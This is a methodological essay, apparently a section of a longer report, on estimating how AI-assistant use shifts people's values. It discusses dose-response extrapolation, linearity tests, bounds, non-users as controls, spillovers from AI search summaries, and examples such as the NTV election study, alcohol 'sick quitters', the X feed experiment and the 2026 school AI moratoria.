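De Chaisemartin and colleagues estimated how two US policy changes affected employment. One, in 2002, let firms immediately deduct part of the cost of new investments from their taxes, which affected counties differently depending on their industries. Only 12 of 2,954 counties had no exposure, so the researchers also used counties with very little. Their estimates were up to almost twice those from the usual regression. The other change removed the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods, and the researchers studied its effect on 103 industries. The estimates based on industries with almost no exposure were statistically significant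 in only one of four years, and in the later years they could not rule out large effects.

Researchers who believe that small doses have no effect can use everyone below a threshold dose as a control. Haxhiu and Helgerman (2024), whose method de Chaisemartin and colleagues discuss, estimate that threshold from the data. This approach could provide many more controls, but in the saturating example it would count people as unaffected when AI had already moved them by three points.

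All of these methods require everyone to have had the same exposure at the first survey. In a panel that began in 2025, people's exposure already differed. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators with Continuous Treatments and No Stayers* (de Chaisemartin, D'Haultfoeuille and Vazquez-Bare, 2024) develops related methods for data in which everyone's exposure changes between surveys.

### The linearity test

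Because near-zero estimates are so imprecise, researchers may prefer to fit a straight line to the whole sample after all. They can test whether that is reasonable. If parallel trends holds and the average effect per hour is the same at every dose, then

average change = change without AI + effect per hour × dose

and the averages must lie on a straight line. If they don't, at least one of the two assumptions is wrong, and de Chaisemartin and colleagues recommend against using the line.

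When a study has only a few different doses, researchers can add the square and higher powers of the dose to the regression and test whether they improve the fit. With many doses, the paper uses a test that Winfried Stute published in 1997. Researchers order people by dose and keep a running total of the gaps between their actual changes and the fitted line. The total stays close to zero if the line is right, but drifts away if the curve bends, because gaps with the same sign cluster together. Researchers then compare this drift with the drift they get after randomly altering the gaps many times.

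In the first example, the average gaps are −0.20, +0.14, +0.15 and −0.09 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of ten points, a study would need about 11,000 people at each of the four doses to have an 80% chance of detecting the bend. A smaller study would probably pass the test and report an effect of 0.3 points.

If the data include people who barely use AI, a pass means that the line continues down to zero exposure. AI has no effect there, so the line's value at zero is the change that would have happened without AI. If parallel trends also holds, a straight line implies that the average effect per hour is the same at every dose.

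Without near-zero users, a perfectly straight line could still give the wrong score at zero exposure. In history D, where any use of AI added four points and each weekly hour another 0.4, the users' average scores lie exactly on a line. Extending that line to zero implies that ten hours add four points, but they add eight. The test would miss this error in a sample of any size, because the observed part of the curve has no bend. The same would happen if the first four points built up smoothly over the first half-hour of use.

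De Chaisemartin and colleagues therefore suggest using the straight line only when the data pass tests for near-zero users, equal trends before exposure, and linearity. The tariff data passed all three once the researchers allowed for each industry's earlier trend. They still call the conclusion tentative, because a linearity test on 103 industries could easily miss a difference in effects.

If no users have near-zero exposure, researchers could assume that the lowest dose would have the same average effect on everyone. Comparing all users with the lightest users then gives the effect of use beyond the lowest dose. In the first example, this effect is 0.4 points for the average user, which is correct for the hours above two but leaves out the 3.2 points from the first two hours.

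### Assuming a formula

Another option is to assume a formula for the whole curve. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers* lets the effect per hour change steadily with the dose, which gives

average change = change without AI + a × dose + b × dose²

Researchers fit this curve to the users' data, and its value at zero exposure is the estimated change without AI. The next table applies this curve and two alternatives to the first example.

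| Formula | Change without AI | Effect of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| With dose² | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| With dose² and dose³ | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| True curve | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The formula with dose³ passes through all four averages exactly but misses more than two-thirds of the effect. A good fit among users is therefore weak evidence that a formula is right below the lowest dose. The earlier version of the paper also advises against trying one formula after another until the data stop rejecting it, partly because the test probably gets worse at detecting errors as the formulas get more flexible.

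### Limits on the effect per hour

Researchers who don't want to assume a formula can set limits on how large the effect could be. Suppose they assume that, at every dose, AI's average effect is between 0 and 2 points per weekly hour. The two-hour users changed by 5.2 points, of which AI could have caused between 0 and 4, so the change without AI was between 1.2 and 5.2 points. Since the average change among all users was 5.6 points, the average total effect is between 0.4 and 4.4 points, a range that includes the true figure of 3.6.

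In simple cases like this one, the lightest users determine both ends of the range:

width of the range = (upper limit − lower limit) × lowest dose

This is the width for the average total effect, and dividing it by the mean dose gives the width for the effect per hour. With limits of 0 and 1 point per hour, the average total effect is uncertain by one point if the lowest dose is one hour, and by four points if it is four hours. Finding a group of much lighter users can therefore reduce uncertainty more than doubling the sample would.

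Each dose gives its own range for the change without AI, and the ranges must overlap if the assumptions hold. If AI's effect is assumed to be between 0 and 0.05 points per hour, the change without AI is at most 5.2 points based on the two-hour users and at least 5.4 based on the five-hour users. These ranges don't overlap, so either the limits on the effect or the assumption of parallel trends is wrong.

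The ranges can overlap even when the limits are wrong. With limits of 0 and 1 point per hour, the ranges overlap and the average total effect appears to be between 0.4 and 2.4 points, but the true effect is 3.6. The two-hour users gained 1.6 points per hour, which is above the upper limit. If any use had an immediate effect, the effect per hour among very light users would be even larger, since a gain of four points from six minutes a week is 40 points per hour.

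Monotonicity is a weaker assumption. If more AI use never lowers the average score, the change without AI was at most the 5.2 points seen among two-hour users. AI then raised the average by at least 0.4 points, and the assumption sets no upper limit. But if more use never raises the score instead, the change without AI was at least the 5.9 points seen among 20-hour users, and AI lowered the average by at least 0.3. The assumption alone determines the direction of the effect, so researchers need a reason for choosing it that doesn't depend on these data.

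De Chaisemartin and colleagues offer a different condition for learning the direction of the average total effect, which is that AI must have affected the lightest users less than the average user, or in the opposite direction. If so, the average change among everyone minus the change among the lightest users has the same sign as the average total effect. In the first example, this difference is 0.4 points, which has the right sign but is about an eighth of the true size. In the non-monotonic case from the earlier table, AI affects the lightest users most, so the difference has the wrong sign.

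The 2026 version of their paper leaves out the bounds based on limits per unit, on the grounds that they will often be too wide to be informative. That seems a good reason not to rely on them alone, but wide bounds still show how much of an estimate depends on the shape of the unseen curve.

### Russian television and the 1999 election

The methods give very different answers in a study of the Russian television channel NTV. In 1999 it was the only national channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared voting in places with better and worse access to the signal. They argued that access was largely a matter of chance after accounting for measured differences between places. They concluded that NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage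 points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

*Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers* re-examines the part of the study that compares changes in voting between 1995 and 1999 across 1,938 subregions. It dates the channel's introduction to 1996, so it treats every subregion as unexposed in 1995. By 1999, coverage ranged from 28% to 91% of the population and averaged 58%.

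The usual regression implies that going from no coverage to full coverage raised the vote for SPS, an opposition party that NTV supported, by 6.65 percentage points. No subregion had either 0% or 100% coverage, so the figure is an extrapolation at both ends.

The data failed the tests for using a straight line. The statistic T was 51.5, far above the threshold of 19, so there were no subregions with near-zero exposure. The linearity test rejected a straight line for four of the five outcomes. Researchers also couldn't check whether the subregions had followed parallel trends earlier, because the data included only one election from before NTV.

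The table compares the regression with the formula that includes dose². Both columns give the estimated effect of full coverage in percentage points.

| Outcome | Straight line | With dose² | Linearity rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPS vote | 6.65 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Yabloko vote | 1.84 | 12.78 | Yes |
| KPRF vote | −2.20 | 12.80 | No |
| LDPR vote | 1.18 | −39.18 | Yes |
| Turnout | −2.06 | −28.19 | Yes |

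For SPS the two estimates are similar, but the second has a standard error of 6.46, so it is compatible with no effect. For Yabloko, the other opposition party that NTV supported, the second estimate is seven times the first. The last two estimates are implausibly large, which suggests that either the formula or the parallel trends assumption is wrong.

The reanalysis then calculated limits for the effect instead, assuming that the average effect of full coverage on the SPS vote was between −13 and 13 points at every level of coverage, about twice the regression estimate in either direction. This gave a range of −2.88 to 9.99 points, even before allowing for sampling error. The simple formula gives a width of 12.6 points (26 × 28 ÷ 58), close to the actual 12.9. To exclude an effect of zero, researchers would have to assume that the effect was never larger than 6.97 points in either direction,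 which is barely above the regression estimate they were trying to check.

Assuming monotonicity, meaning that NTV never reduced the SPS vote, gives a more useful answer. If trends were also parallel, the reported bounds imply that full coverage raised the vote by at least about 3.4 points, before accounting for sampling error. Assuming monotonicity is reasonable because NTV was known to support SPS. Researchers studying AI could similarly justify assuming a direction of influence if they had measured an assistant's stance profile in advance.

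The effect of coverage may also vary from place to place. The working paper *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) reported that NTV had less influence on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more influence on retired people, who watched much more television. If the shares of these groups differed between subregions with high and low coverage, the effect per point of coverage would differ too.

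The reanalysis does not show that NTV had no effect. The working paper also found that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for opposition parties, after controlling for their voting intentions a month earlier. That finding doesn't depend on extending a curve to zero coverage. But the size of the total effect is much less certain than the original standard error of 1.40 points suggests.

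### Reporting an extrapolated effect

A study that estimates AI's total effect on values should give readers enough information to judge the extrapolation:

- State the lowest dose, the second-lowest and the mean, and how many people used AI for less than, say, half an hour a week.
- Plot the average change at each dose, and draw the part of the curve below the lowest dose in a different style.
- Report the test for near-zero users, and say whether the doses came from logs or from rounded answers.
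- If near-zero users serve as controls, give the bandwidth and the number of people within it, and repeat the estimate with half and twice that bandwidth.
- Next to the linearity test, report how large a bend the study could have detected.
- Correct for random error in the dose before extrapolating.
- Choose several curve shapes before looking at the results, including one that rises steeply near zero, and report the total effect under each.
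- Explain where any limits on the effect per hour came from, and how wide they can be before the range includes zero.
- Report the effect of use beyond the lowest dose separately from the total, with the assumption that each one needs.

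## Whether non-users and former users represent zero exposure

Most surveys include some people who say they don't use AI. Researchers could treat them as the zero-exposure group instead of extrapolating to zero, but some of them used an assistant in the past, and nearly all live among people who use one now.

### Three meanings of zero

"Zero exposure" can describe a person who has never used AI, a person who has stopped using it, or a world without AI. Researchers learn something different from comparing users with each of these.

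| Comparison for current users | What researchers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| People who have never used AI, in a world where others do | How much a person's own use adds while everyone else carries on |
| People who have stopped | What would happen to users who gave AI up |
| The same users in a world without AI | How much AI has changed users' values in total |

A parent deciding whether to give a child a chatbot needs a comparison between users and people who have never used one. An adult thinking of cancelling a subscription needs a comparison between current and former users. Researchers who want to know how much of a country's value drift AI caused need a comparison with a world without AI.

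The earlier notation can be extended to show the difference. Let Y(d, s) be a person's score when their own dose is d and the people and institutions around them use AI by an amount s. Then

total effect = Y(d, s) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(d, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the person's own use. The second is the effect that everyone else's use would have on a person who never used an assistant. A comparison with people who have never used AI can estimate only the first bracket. Former users don't fit this notation, because their scores may also depend on their past use.

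### Why abstainers are unusual

Many studies comparing drinkers with abstainers found a J-shaped curve, in which light drinkers died at a lower rate than abstainers and heavy drinkers at a higher rate. But some abstainers had given up alcohol because they were ill. *Alcohol consumption, drinking patterns, and ischemic heart disease* credits Shaper and colleagues with naming these people "sick quitters". It also reports pooled evidence that former drinkers died of heart disease more often than lifetime abstainers, by 54% among women and 25% among men.

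*Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) combined 107 studies of more than 4.8 million people. In 86 of the studies, the abstainers included former drinkers, occasional drinkers or both. Before adjustment, people who drank up to about two drinks a day had a 15% lower risk of death than abstainers. Adjusting for this misclassification and for other differences between the studies shrank the gap to 7%, which was no longer statistically significant. The heaviest drinkers' risk was 35% higher than abstainers' both before and after adjustment.

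Sick quitters are probably only part of the explanation. Suppose a fifth of the recorded abstainers are former drinkers, whose risk is 26% higher than that of lifetime abstainers (the meta-analysis's adjusted estimate). They would raise the whole group's risk by about 5%, making light drinking look about 5% safer than it is. Light drinkers also tend to have healthier diets, more exercise and higher incomes, and even lifetime abstainers may have been in poorer health to begin with. The meta-analysis therefore repeated its comparison with a different reference group, people who had less than one drink a week, who are the equivalent of near-zero AI users. Light drinkers' risk was then only 3% lower, and this difference was also not significant.

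People who avoid AI are unusual, like Hirsch's non-viewers in the television studies. Gottfried and colleagues asked American non-users why they don't use chatbots. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. Users and non-users may therefore have valued privacy differently before assistants existed. Lower-income adults are also less likely to use chatbots (41%) than upper-income adults (66%).

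A survey that asks only about current use can also count former users as non-users. Suppose AI has raised current users' independence scores by four points. Suppose also that a fifth of the people who report no use are former users whose scores AI raised by eight points, and who then quit because they no longer wanted to rely on a machine. If the other non-users' scores haven't changed, the average for all non-users has risen by 1.6 points, and comparing the two groups gives an effect of 2.4 points instead of four. Surveys should ask whether people have ever used an assistant, and when and why they stopped.

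### Indirect exposure

Suppose AI has raised users' scores by four points. It has also raised non-users' scores by three points, even though none of them has ever opened an assistant, because they read AI summaries and take advice from friends and colleagues who use assistants. If nothing else has changed, researchers who treat the non-users as unexposed will estimate AI's effect on users at one point instead of four. If half the population uses AI, it has raised the national average by 3.5 points, but the comparison implies only 0.5.

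The one-point difference equals the effect of users' own use only if contact alone would also have moved users by three points. If users have fewer close friends and contact would have moved them by only two points, their own use added two. Economists call effects that reach people through others *spillovers*. Spillovers can also make AI's effect look too large. If AI doesn't change its users' values but non-users react against it by valuing independence two points more, the two groups will differ by two points and the users will appear to have changed.

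Search engines are probably the most common source of indirect exposure. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of US adults at least sometimes come across these summaries, and another 13% aren't sure how often they do. People who don't recognize the summaries can't report them, so some people who seem unexposed may have read many of them.

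In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American searches between March and April 2026. Google showed an AI summary for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. At the overall rate, someone who makes ten searches a day would see about 500 summaries a year, though trending searches may not resemble that person's searches.

AI summaries were much less common for politically sensitive topics. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, only 15% said they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, but 62% were likely to use Google Search. Many of the searchers may therefore have seen no AI summary of the candidates. However, 62% of the voters polled also expected to learn about candidates from friends, family or colleagues, some of whom will have asked a chatbot.

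AI summaries in search results can influence people who never asked for them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with mock search pages on four public issues, including raw milk. Some pages had an AI summary emphasizing benefits or harms, and others had only the ordinary results. The summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies, even when placed halfway down the page. The experiment measured attitudes to specific issues, which may be easier to change than basic values.

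When a real search page shows an AI summary, people may read little else. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on fewer links and were more likely to end their browsing session when a summary appeared.

Non-users are also exposed to AI through work. Gottfried and colleagues report that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work. If coworkers were a random sample of workers, a non-user in a team of ten would have about a 99% chance of working with at least one user. Real teams are less mixed, since AI use varies widely between occupations. But few office workers can avoid emails, reports and decisions that a chatbot helped to produce, and they often can't tell which ones those are.

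Some spillovers don't involve AI-written text. In the trial by Zhao et al. (a different Zhao) that asked people to give up AI assistants, some participants began asking friends, relatives and colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. This suggests that people ask those around them for less help when they use assistants. A non-user could become lonelier or more independent because friends ask for their advice less often.

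### Why stopping may not undo an effect

Former users have the same indirect exposure as other non-users, and they may also keep the effects of their own use. Someone who changed jobs on an assistant's advice will still have the new job and colleagues after closing the account.

How long AI's effect on a former user lasts depends on the effect's half-life. If AI has raised a person's score by four points and the half-life is ten weeks, the effect takes about 43 weeks to fall to 0.2 points. If the half-life is 100 weeks, it takes more than eight years, about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

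*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that starting and stopping use of an algorithmic feed can have unequal effects. Users of the social network X could choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, or an algorithmic feed, which reordered posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

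Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on shifted their opinions on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The table gives three of the results for this group.

| Political opinion | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
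| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

Among people who had used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. The opinions of those who switched it off differed by only 0.02 standard deviations from those of people who kept it, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 in the opposite direction. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. These outcomes are political, but the stability of party identification is a reason to expect basic values to change slowly too.

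The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%). Those accounts would still appear in their chronological feeds. People who switched the algorithm off generally kept following the same accounts, so they could still see posts from people they had found through the algorithm.

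This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Researchers assigned the feeds at random during the seven weeks, but people had chosen their earlier feed themselves. Those who had chosen the algorithm may never have been influenced by it, in which case there was no influence to undo. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for differences such as age and education, but they couldn't rule out unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. In a stronger test, researchers would switch the algorithm on for a random group and later switch it off for a random half of that group.

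People who switched the algorithm off also stayed on X. Leaving a platform entirely may have a larger effect. In a 2018 trial that Gauthier and colleagues cite, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. Giving up AI assistants is more like leaving a platform than switching off its algorithm, though an assistant's past advice may still affect a person's life.

### After a break from AI assistants

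In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, people were assigned to a one-day or fourteen-day break from AI, during which a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Two weeks after the trial ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, people assigned to the longer break were still less lonely than those assigned to the shorter one, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. The trial did not measure how much people valued autonomy, which is different from feeling autonomous.

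These results suggest that even a short break can have effects that last after it ends. But at the follow-up, people who took the longer break said they were using AI less than the others, so their lower use may have kept loneliness down, though ChatGPT records from those who shared them showed no significant difference in use. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI in exchange for money, so the most committed users may have refused to take part.

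The trial estimates what happens when an individual stops using AI while their friends and colleagues continue. If everyone in a town stopped at once, they might spend even more time together, or their values might change in ways that an individual's break would not reveal.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

In autumn 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States stopped many students from using generative AI at school. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, from preschool to 8th grade, or about age 13 (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, but only on the district's own devices (Los Angeles Times, *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use*, 2026).

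Neither policy creates an unexposed group. Children can still use AI at home, and Los Angeles had no policy on students' own devices when it disclosed the moratorium. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports a Pew survey in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot and more than a quarter used one daily. Both districts also let teachers keep using AI, so a child who never uses a chatbot may still be taught a lesson that a teacher planned with one. New York makes exceptions for some students, including those who need assistive technology or are learning English.

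Many students had also had years to use AI. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that both districts blocked ChatGPT within about two months of its release but were moving away from those bans by the following summer. A teenager in 2026 could therefore have stopped using AI at school while still using it at home.

Researchers could still compare these districts with similar ones that allow AI, but they would be estimating the effect of the whole policy. Both districts also limited screen time, so students' values might change because they spent less time on computers of any kind. Comparing New York's 8th graders with its 9th graders wouldn't help much either, because the city's high-school pilots cover at most 50,000 students and two of the five tools are limited to 15 or 20 minutes a week.

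The bans may also increase confounding. In *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (Education Week, 2026), Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education nonprofit Digital Promise, said that children from better-off families would still get access to AI. If he is right, AI use will depend more on family income than it did when schools provided it, so heavy and light users will differ more in ways other than their AI use.

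### Earlier surveys and late access

Surveys from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 come closer to zero exposure to AI assistants, because nobody had used ChatGPT or received advice from someone who had. But people were already exposed to other kinds of AI, such as the feed algorithm that Twitter (now X) introduced in 2016, so researchers have to say which technology they mean by "zero exposure."

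To estimate what people's values would have been in 2026 without assistants, researchers must assume either that values would have stayed as they were in the early survey or that they would have continued an earlier trend. In the example at the beginning, the average independence score rose from 50 in 2022 to 54 in 2026. If it had risen from 48 to 50 over the previous four years, continuing that trend would give 52 in 2026. The remaining two points would then be the combined effect of AI and everything else that was new after 2022.

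The surveys must also have asked the same questions in the same way. Someone who was ten in 2022 has no earlier adult score, so researchers would have to compare that person with people who reached the same age before 2022, and assume that the two generations would have held similar values without AI.

Places that received AI later can show how values were changing over the same period where it had not yet arrived. Xu and colleagues cite figures showing that Google's AI summaries expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025. Researchers could compare early and late countries if values in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the summaries. They would also have to assume that the late countries had little exposure by other routes, such as chatbots or texts from abroad, and that Google's launch order was unrelated to changes in values.

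A gap of a year or so may be too short for studying value drift. Website traffic can respond immediately, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that the summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. But if values take several years to respond, the countries that got the summaries later will already have them before researchers can detect a difference. Even if researchers could detect one, the comparison would measure the effect of search summaries in countries that mostly already had chatbots.

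### Communities that use AI by different amounts

Comparing whole communities can capture effects that pass between users and non-users. Rose used the same idea when he looked beyond Scotland to places with harder water. Suppose using AI adds one point to a person's independence score. Suppose also that contact with users adds six points times the share of the community that uses AI, for users and non-users alike.

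| Share who use AI | Change among non-users | Change among users | Difference | Community average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1 | 4.9 |

Users and non-users differ by one point in every community, however much AI has changed the community as a whole. The community averages differ by 2.8 points between the first and last rows. A line through those averages reaches zero when nobody uses AI, so in this example the line gives the correct total effect.

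This comparison works with real data only if the communities' values would have changed equally without AI. That is doubtful if high-use communities are richer, younger or more urban, but surveys from before 2022 can show whether their values were already changing at different rates. People must also not have moved between communities because of their values, and most of their contact with AI users must be local. National news and search engines reach every community, so any effect they have everywhere will cancel out of the comparison.

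Comparing communities with different levels of AI use seems the best of the three substitutes when good earlier surveys exist, because it accounts for national events and includes local spillovers. But researchers need many communities, since surveying more people in the same ten towns doesn't add towns to compare. They also have to estimate the average for a community with no users by extending a line from communities that have them. If contact with users has its full effect of three points once a tenth of people use AI, the averages will be 3.3 where 30% use it and 3.7 where 70% do. A line through those averages gives three points at zero use, which researchers would wrongly attribute to other causes.
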